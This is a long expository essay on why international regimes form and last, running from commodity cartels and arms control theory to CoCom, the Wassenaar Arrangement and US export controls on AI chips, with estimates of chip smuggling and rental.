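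The economist Christopher Gilbert subtitled his article *International Commodity Agreements* "an obituary notice" (Gilbert 1996). A year earlier, in *International Commodity Control*, Gilbert (1995) had linked the loss of support for such agreements in general to a change in economic policy. Producing countries had come to care more about efficiency and quality than about marketing boards and quotas. Higher prices also created winners and losers within both producing and consuming countries, so governments had less reason to bargain as two opposing camps. This helps explain why nobody rebuilt the agreements after they failed, though it does less to explain why the tin agreement ran out of money when it did in 1985.

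Krasner had predicted much of this in *Oil Is the Exception* (1974), when some American commentators expected a series of new OPECs. He argued that the main oil exporters could afford to lose some sales and that the Arab producers shared a political cause. Most exporters of copper or coffee had neither advantage. Chile's conduct in the copper council supports the argument about money.

Later writers give more weight to OPEC's flexibility. The World Economic Forum's *What can history tell us about cartels in commodity markets?* (2015) points out that OPEC, unlike the earlier agreements, has no written rules for intervening in the market, so it can be inactive for years and then resume. That makes its survival a poor measure of its power, as does Colgan's finding that its members regularly exceeded their quotas.

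Exporters of the metals used in batteries and solar panels may now be tempted to form cartels. Baffes, Nagle and Streifel (2025), in *International Commodity Agreements and Cartels*, expect that they could succeed briefly but would then face the same problems as tin and coffee producers.

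## How scholars explain when regimes form and last

Political scientists have tried since the 1970s to explain why some regimes last longer than others. The International Tin Council went bankrupt despite having a treaty, a staff and a stockpile of tin, while GATT, which began without a formal organisation, outlived it. Krasner listed self-interest, power, norms, custom and knowledge as possible causes of regimes, and other scholars built theories on one or two of these. According to E-International Relations, there are several theories of regimes rather than a single one.

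### A dominant state

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argues in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Depression of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilizing the world economy. In his account, stability requires one country to keep its market open to surplus goods, go on lending abroad in bad times and supply cash in a panic. Britain could no longer afford to do this after the First World War, and the United States was unwilling.

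Every country benefits from such services whether or not it helps pay for them, so most countries leave the cost to others. A hegemon benefits enough to pay for them alone. Robert Gilpin gave a harsher account in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), arguing that the winners of great wars write rules that suit them and uphold those rules with money and force. Over time, upholding the rules costs more and technology spreads to rivals, until one is strong enough to challenge the rules.

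Krasner tested the idea on trade in a 1976 article, *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*. The idea fitted the years from 1820 to 1900 and from 1945 to 1960, but not 1900 to 1913, the years between the wars, or the 1960s, when trade stayed open although American dominance was shrinking. Krasner explained the exceptions by arguing that governments keep to an old policy until a crisis forces them to change it.

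The years just after 1945, when the United States was at its most dominant, are a useful test of whether dominance produces regimes. GATT dates from then, but so do the Baruch Plan and the International Trade Organization, which both failed partly because they lacked support in Washington. The United States was powerful enough to create regimes but did not always want to.

The theory fits sugar and coffee better. The sugar convention depended on the British market and effectively ended when Britain left, and the coffee quotas collapsed as the United States lost interest in them. Saudi Arabia played a similar role within OPEC until 1985, when it was no longer willing to keep cutting its output. But the telegraph union of 1865 had no hegemon, and oil consumers founded the International Energy Agency just after the United States had lost its spare oil capacity.

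Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argued that hegemonic stability theory leaves three things unexplained: why regimes change years after power has shifted, why some institutions outlast others in the same field, and why regimes were so much more extensive in the 1980s than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain was supposedly dominant. By 1982, some researchers were questioning whether Britain had been a hegemon. The tariff treaties of the 1860s support their doubts, since France did most of the bargaining that spread them.

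### A small group instead of a hegemon

Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a few large states can together do what a hegemon does. Suppose keeping markets open in a crisis costs 30 and brings the world benefits of 50, with each country's share of the benefits proportional to its size.

| Size of the largest countries | Benefit to each | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
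| One with 70 percent of the world economy | 35 | That country alone |
| Three with 25 percent each | 12.5 | All three, at 10 each |
| Ten with 10 percent each | 5 | At least seven have to agree |

When three large countries fund a service that costs 30, each pays 10 and gains 12.5. If one stops paying, the other two together gain only 25, which is less than the cost, so they stop too. Each country knows this, so it has a reason to keep paying. With ten countries, three can avoid paying without ending the service, and every country would like to be one of the three.

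Snidal also pointed out that many benefits of cooperation are not open to everyone. After 1860, France reserved its lower duties for countries that signed treaties, which gave other countries a reason to sign. Cooperation may even become more likely as a hegemon declines, because the next largest states can no longer count on the hegemon to maintain the regime.

World trade since 2017 is a partial test. Other governments have largely kept up the existing rules without American support, but the stalled reform talks suggest that building new ones has been harder.

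### Shared interests and cheaper bargaining

The theory of hegemony deals only with what Keohane called the supply of regimes. He asked why governments want regimes when they could make separate agreements as needed.

One explanation of why regimes form draws on a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase. If the law makes clear who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information and bargaining takes no effort or money, the parties to a dispute can reach an efficient settlement themselves. International politics meets none of these conditions, so a regime is useful if it makes obligations clearer, information better or bargaining easier. In 1947, 23 countries met at a single conference in Geneva. They concluded 123 bilateral agreements among 253 possible pairs of countries, and a shared rule extended every tariff cut to all 23. Arranging the same cuts through separate conferences would have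 taken far longer, and each pair would have had to guess what the others would offer next.

Keohane compares regimes to contracts rather than to weak governments. Members often bend or renegotiate the rules, but they still know from them roughly what to expect of one another. States join when they expect to be better off inside than outside, although powerful states may first have made staying outside worse. A regime that benefits its members may also harm others, as a cartel does.

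Keohane distinguished regimes that control their members' behaviour from regimes that insure members against trouble from outside, and expected the second kind to become more common as Western dominance declined. The oil-sharing system of 1974 is a clear example of that kind. *After Hegemony* adds that regimes are easier to keep than to create, because members have already done the work of setting them up. Keohane could therefore explain why a regime might survive the decline of the state that founded it, as the trade rules largely have.

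This theory has trouble explaining why some regimes with good information ended, as the tariff and naval treaties did. The tin council published statistics and met regularly until its money ran out. Keohane makes shared interests a condition for any regime, so these endings do not refute the theory, but they limit its use for prediction, because a scholar can always say after a collapse that the shared interest had gone.

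### A long future makes bargaining harder

Patience makes a deal easier to keep but, as Fearon argues, harder to reach.

Suppose that two exporters must choose between a deal that pays A 4 and B 2 in every round and one that pays A 2 and B 4. Until they agree, each gets 1. B can accept the worse deal now or hold out for one round in the hope that A gives in. If p is the chance that A gives in, and d is again the weight on the next round, holding out pays when

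p > (1 − d) / 2d.

At d = 0.8, B needs at least a 1 in 8 chance that A will give in to make holding out worthwhile. At d = 0.95, a 1 in 38 chance is enough. A makes the same calculation, so two patient exporters can go many rounds without a deal, even though both would prefer a deal to none. Either side may also bluff about the least it would accept.

Fearon suggests that this explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the older theory does. Several other cases fit. Coffee exporters disagreed over shares in 1989, and OPEC's members quarrel over baselines, which affect every later quota. In 1972 the United States accepted a lower ceiling on missile launchers than the Soviet Union in a five-year agreement, but Congress then demanded equal numbers in any permanent treaty.

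A negotiator can respond by making the first deal short or easy to revise, but members of a short deal have less to lose by cheating near its end.

### Agreement among experts

Governments may not know what their interests are until somebody explains how a problem works. Peter Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic communities" for the networks of recognised experts who do this, and who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. Haas had studied pollution in the Mediterranean, where countries otherwise hostile to each other agreed on a joint plan in 1975. Support for the plan was strongest in countries where marine scientists had gained posts in government.

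Emanuel Adler (1992) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation*. In the late 1950s a group of American strategists and scientists worked out why two enemies might both be safer with limits on their weapons. If each side can retaliate after any attack, neither has a reason to strike first, but missile defences can upset this balance by making retaliation uncertain. Members of the group took posts in the Kennedy administration and explained their reasoning to Soviet scientists at private conferences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still dismissed the argument against missile defences in 1967, but his government signed a treaty restricting them in 1972.

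Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their forces had nearly caught up with America's, and they feared losing a race in defensive technology. It is safer to credit the experts with the form of the treaty than with the decision to have one, because limits on purely defensive weapons made little sense without their theory.

Expert agreement has often had little influence. Oppenheimer and the other consultants of 1946 agreed on international ownership of atomic plants, and were wrong about denaturing. More than a thousand American economists asked Hoover to veto the Smoot-Hawley tariff, but he signed it. Experts had the most influence in Paris in 1865, when the directors of the telegraph networks wrote most of the text. They ran the systems they were writing rules for, and their governments had little to lose by following their advice.

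### Crisis, and not knowing who will gain

Oran Young thought that the theories of hegemony and bargaining costs both missed how negotiators reach agreement. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), he argued that they succeed more often when they cannot tell how a rule will affect their own country, because they then have a reason to choose one that is fair to everyone. An outside shock also helps. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on conventions on warning and assistance. Young also stressed solutions that are simple enough to remember, ways to check compliance, and individual leaders who broker deals.

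Young expected long-lasting rules to be easier to agree on because nobody can foresee their own position decades ahead. Fearon expected them to be harder because more is at stake. The cases suggest that each can be right. No oil importer knew in 1974 which country the next embargo would target, so an oil-sharing formula was insurance for all of them. But each party to a naval ratio or an export quota can see immediately where it will stand, as Iraq and Kazakhstan could from OPEC+'s new capacity estimates.

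Many of the regimes followed shocks. The embargo of 1973 led to the International Energy Agency within about a year, and India's nuclear test led to the first meetings of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the Depression helped to end low tariffs, and even the shock of the atomic bomb produced no agreement in 1946. A crisis pushes governments to negotiate, but it can also make them less willing to depend on one another.

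Domestic political change is another source of uncertainty. According to New Books Network's summary of political scientist Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership transitions and social unrest can make arms control possible. A War on the Rocks article by Vaynman and Naomi Egel finds that countries have reached arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so they do not always need to wait for relations to improve.

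### Why inspections can be dangerous

Inspecting a country's weapons can make the country easier to attack, a problem that agreements on tariffs and coffee do not raise. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this problem to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arming is enormously expensive and they could in principle negotiate the same result for less. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn where its military targets are.

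Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Let q be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G the gain from success, k the cost of trying, and R the reward for keeping the deal, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out. Let t be the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount for time, the deal holds when

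[q + (1 − q)t] × R ≥ qG − k.

If q = 0.1, G = 60, k = 1 and R = 10, cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, so t must be at least 0.44. If the weapon takes longer to build and q falls to 0.05, cheating is worth 2 and t need only be 0.16. Navies could limit battleships without inspectors because battleships take a long time to build.

Suppose spies and satellites provide a t of 0.3 and the deal requires 0.44. Inspections can make up the difference. But each increase in t also reveals more about the host's defences, and at some level the watching state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If that level is 0.6, any t between 0.44 and 0.6 will work, but if it is 0.4, no amount of inspection can satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

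They examine three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The agency that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were both possible hiding places and his homes. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him.
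- **The great powers between the wars.** Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly serve a war. Britain refused them for fear of showing how low its military stocks had fallen, which would have made its promise to defend France look worthless.
- **Medium-range missiles in the 1980s.** These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty of 1987 worked because negotiators chose narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of a permitted one.

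Iraq is the most vivid example of this mechanism, but Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say that full inspections would have reassured the United States and avoided the 2003 war. The United States invaded even after inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme, so a government may have reasons for war other than doubt about weapons.

The theory also suggests some remedies. A trusted third party can inspect and report only whether the host is complying, though the host has to believe that the team includes no spies. Better satellites reduce the need for inspectors. Agreements should be easier between open societies, which have fewer secrets to expose.

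### When civilian and military uses look alike

Almost every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use reveals little about whether states can limit it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask more precisely how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy have adopted the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and what they see reveals more about other weapons and industries when the technology is widely used.

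Their 24 cases are meant to cover every technology with which states have armed themselves in modern times. Some changed over time, which brings the count to 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both features, looked for agreements and failed negotiations, and judged whether problems of information had shaped the outcome. The following counts are based on their main table.

| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
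|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

The one agreement in the last row, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. Three of the sixteen in the second row were terms that victors imposed on a defeated country. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral.

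Weapons in space became harder to regulate as they became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the United States refused. Inspections might have resolved this dispute, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

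Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but the technology is separate from most other military and civilian activity, so inspecting it reveals little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but not that inspections would endanger the rest of their defences. They also saw some benefit in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

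The table supports the theory's claim about whether uses look alike much better than its claim about breadth of use. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart and in only 4 of the other 11. Among those 11, the gap between narrow and wide use rests on a few cases and a doubtful choice about how to classify them. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same, with narrow military and wide civilian use, but place them in different rows. If both counted as widely used, states would have reached agreements in two of six wide-use episodes and two of five narrow-use ones, and the expected difference would nearly disappear. If both counted as narrow, the difference would grow, with agreements in none of four wide-use episodes and four of seven narrow-use ones. Breadth of use does seem to affect what kind of inspections states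 accept, which is the other half of the theory.

Technological and political explanations can also be hard to separate. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to a change in the missiles, which moved into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened within a few years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

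Vaynman and Volpe's study leaves out components that are not themselves weapons, such as microprocessors. They say that most of these technologies would count as widely used, with military and civilian versions that are hard to tell apart, and that no international agreement limits them. Including them would have made the results look stronger, but states often had little to gain from limiting them anyway. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the same category, and suggest rules on how states use it instead of limits on what they possess.

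### The sceptics and the institutionalist reply

Susan Strange, who doubted that most regimes could survive a shift in bargaining power, also criticised the study of regimes in *Cave! Hic Dragones* (1982) as a passing fashion built on a vague word. She argued that it was biased towards order, particularly American order, and paid too little attention to change and to markets and firms. The oil cases support her point about markets and firms. For decades companies fixed output and prices among themselves, and a scholar who looked only at treaties would have missed these arrangements.

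In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests and would behave in much the same way without them. He also thought that theories that treat cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation overlook a second one, states' fear that a partner may gain more than they do. He used Keohane's own evidence against him, citing the International Energy Agency's failure to stop importers from competing for oil in 1979.

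Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that governments would hardly put so much effort into building and keeping institutions that had no effect. They argued that worry about relative gains is strong in some situations and weak in others, and that institutions can ease it by showing how the gains are divided. They accepted that institutions reflect power and interests, but held that institutions also change what governments do.

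To judge between the two views, a researcher needs to know what the same governments would have done without the rules. The naval treaties and the missile limits come close to showing this, because the same states held back on battleships and launchers but raced to build the cruisers and warheads they had left unlimited. These rules changed what states built, even if they did not reduce the rivalry behind it. The sceptics have the stronger case on OPEC, since Colgan found no clear effect of membership on output.

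### The agreements that never happened

All of these theories draw mainly on regimes that exist or once did. Governments leave treaties and archives when they succeed in forming a regime, but much less evidence when they give up early or never start. If Fearon's model is right, they often give up or never start where cheating is hard to catch.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose states could have formed regimes on 100 subjects, there was a crisis in 90 of them, and regimes formed on 20. A scholar who studies only those 20 finds that 18 followed a crisis and concludes that crises produce regimes. But 72 of the 80 subjects without a regime also had a crisis. Regimes formed on 20 percent of subjects both with a crisis (18 of 90) and without one (2 of 10).

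Real cases show the same difficulty. GATT and the Washington naval treaty followed world wars, but so did the Baruch Plan, the trade organisation and the arms-traffic convention of 1919, which all failed. Vaynman and Volpe avoid some of the bias by starting from a list of technologies instead of a list of treaties. They still have to judge why nobody tried to limit some of those technologies.

The table below includes four failures for this reason. Nearly every row has a prior shock, so shocks do not distinguish the successes from the failures. A dominant state does not distinguish them either, since one was present for some of the longest regimes and for two plans that never took effect. Good counting made limits possible but did not make them last, as happened with the tariff and naval treaties. Several surviving regimes have let members break the rules without leaving, which may partly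 explain why they have lasted. These patterns are only suggestive because there are so few cases and so many conditions.

| Case | Holders | Dominant state | Prior shock | Ease of counting | Enforcement | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff treaties, 1860 | Two, then most of Europe | Britain, but France led the bargaining | Tension over Italy | High | Protest or higher duties | Low tariffs for about 20 years |
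| Telegraph union, 1865 | 20 states | None | None, only growing traffic | High | Largely self-enforcing | Since 1865, now the ITU |
| Sugar convention, 1902 | Nine signatories | Britain, as the main buyer | Price collapse | Fairly high | Duty equal to the subsidy | 1903 to 1913 |
| Arms-traffic convention, 1919 | Many sellers and buyers | None | World war | Low | Export licences | Largely ineffective |
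| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Five navies | None at sea | World war and building race | High for ships, lower for weight | No set penalty | 1923 to 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One state with the bomb | United States | Atomic bomb | High under international ownership | Punishment without a veto | Never began |
| GATT and WTO, 1947 | 23, then most of the world | United States | Depression and war | High for tariffs | Limited retaliation, weaker since 2019 | Since 1948 |
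| International Trade Organization, 1948 | 53 signatories | United States | Depression and war | Mixed | Possible referral to a court | Never began |
| Coffee agreement, 1962 | 32 exporters, 22 importers | United States, as a major buyer | Price fall and Cuban revolution | High, except for sales outside | Importers' customs officers | Quotas on and off to 1989 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five recognised nuclear states | Two superpowers | Cuban crisis and China's test | High for declared material, low for secret plants | Security Council | Since 1970 |
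| Missile and warhead limits, 1972 | Two | None | Cuban crisis, then rough parity | High for silos, lower for warheads | Threat to build more | 1972 to 2026, with gaps |
| Copper exporters' cuts, 1974 | Four | None | Price fall | Fairly high | None | About two years |
| Oil-sharing system, 1974 | 16 importers at first | United States, weakened | Oil embargo | High for stocks | No set penalty | Since 1974, full sharing never used |
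| OPEC quotas, 1982 | About a dozen | Saudi Arabia | Falling demand | Disputed | Occasional Saudi price wars | Since 1982, often exceeded |

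## Export controls on arms and technology, from 1949 to AI chips

Oil and coffee quotas limit what the members of an agreement may sell to anyone, while export controls keep particular goods from particular buyers, who have not agreed to the restrictions. Governments coordinate these controls through supplier clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because a government that refuses a sale on its own may simply lose the order to another country's exporters.

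### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

As the Cold War began, the United States tightened its controls on trade with the Soviet Union, but Western European factories could supply many of the same goods. In November 1949 the United States agreed with Britain, France and several of their neighbours to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. The committee had no treaty behind it and met in Paris, largely in secret. It eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

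The members kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or, soon afterwards, to China. If a British company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the British government could refuse on its own, but to approve the sale it needed an exception from the committee, which any other member could block. Adding goods to the lists also required unanimity, so the United States could stop its allies from selling listed goods but could not lengthen the lists without their agreement.

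The United States had other ways to press its allies. In the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents always waived the penalty for allies. It also required foreign companies to get its permission before selling products with American parts to the East.

In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that allied compliance depended heavily on whether Washington wanted a strategic embargo or economic warfare. A strategic embargo withholds goods with a direct military use, while economic warfare withholds anything that would strengthen the other side's economy. Western European governments supported the strategic embargo for four decades but accepted economic warfare only for a few years around the Korean War. They got the lists of restricted goods cut sharply in 1954, and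 in 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter limits on trade with China.

Even that support varied with American conduct. In Mastanduno's account, CoCom worked best when the United States accepted controls at least as strict as those it asked of others, ran its own licensing competently and did not use exceptions to win business. In the 1970s the United States became the largest user of exceptions, and its allies grew less careful. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment built under American licences. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

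### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

From 1982 to 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, shipped the Soviet Union large milling machines that could cut ship propellers into complex shapes. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied computer controls for them. CoCom's members had banned such sales, so the exporters described a simpler model in their licence application. A former employee of the trading company that arranged the sale wrote to CoCom at the end of 1985, and the affair became public in 1987.

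American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. The submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, so how much the machines contributed is uncertain. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan and Norway strengthened their export controls.

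This violation took about three years to detect, and might have taken much longer if an insider had not talked. CoCom had no inspectors, and officials in Tokyo and Oslo had trusted their exporters' paperwork. The punishment hurt Toshiba because it needed American customers, much as the sugar convention's penalties had depended on the British market.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty

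CoCom's members closed it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods but has no list of target countries. Members set the control lists by consensus, and each decides for itself whether to license a sale. If one member has refused to sell a sensitive item, another may still approve the same sale and need only report it.

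A CoCom member could veto another member's sale, but a Wassenaar member can veto only changes to the control lists. Russia has blocked additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the United States, Britain, Japan and others have adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. China is not a member of Wassenaar.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013, is legally binding but leaves licensing to each government. It covers conventional weapons from small arms to warships. A party must refuse a sale if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other sales, it must assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if the risk is "overriding". Parties report their exports every year, but the treaty has no inspectors or penalties.

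More than 110 countries have joined the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 renounced any obligation under it. Russia and India never signed, while China joined in 2020. The arms convention of 1919 had failed partly because the United States refused to ratify it, but France, Germany and Britain joined the Arms Trade Treaty without the United States.

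### The American chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and many of the machines for making advanced chips, to China. It consulted allies but acted alone. The rules also apply abroad, so a factory in Taiwan that uses American machinery or software, as all the most advanced factories do, needs an American licence to supply these AI chips to China. CoCom-era rules applied to foreign products that contained American parts, while the 2022 rules apply to foreign chips made with American tools.

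Companies train large AI models by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The 2022 rules therefore covered chips that combined fast processing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped link speed from the test and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

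TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The main export limit was 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has a large, fast memory, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

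*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how many chips Chinese customers legally bought under each set of rules. It converts them into "H100-equivalents" according to their processing speed.

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
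| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The H800 processes data as fast as the H100, so in their first year the rules did little to limit the processing power China could buy.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

The United States could not control chipmaking machines on its own, because other countries' companies make essential equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only producer of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies make other essential machines. Chipmaking equipment is a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few producers that they can cut others off.

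The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands restricted more lithography machines in September. The three governments never published their agreement, and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules named China as the target.

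Dutch and Japanese limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers still do not fully match American ones. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American senators have proposed compelling both countries to adopt the same limits as the United States. The pipeline dispute of 1982 suggests that this could backfire unless the two governments also see the newly restricted machines as a military danger.

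### The diffusion rule and licensed sales to China

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen close partners could have imported them fairly freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained barred. In effect, the United States would have set quotas on computing power for other countries without their agreement.

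Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the meantime it was unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy the best chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued guidance in 2026 saying the subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

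Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about the same processing score as the H100 but more memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, now judges applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone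 who uses them remotely.

The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could produce itself that year. Very few have reached China. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but that Chinese customs officers were still blocking the chips in September.

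### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated both flows. To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, it collected indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. To estimate how many reached buyers, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each might sell. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

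Known allegations of diversion involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later counted at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

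The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases did reach China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 190,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 |

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 (CNAS (2025)). ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same model.

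Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but rarely by a factor of six. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. The number is small, but most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

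American authorities punish violations. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling chip technology to China. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, accounted for $252 million of that, after shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. If fines are twice the value of the goods, as in that case, a company with a profit margin of 30 percent would on average lose money by smuggling if investigators caught more than 15 percent of such sales. Fines deter shell companies less, because a shell company can close before anyone collects.

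### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that by early 2026 renting had become their largest source of computing power.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
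| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection seems weak, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

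Some of the suppliers were Chinese-owned. The American government blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but not its California subsidiary, Aivres. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years. Customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers.

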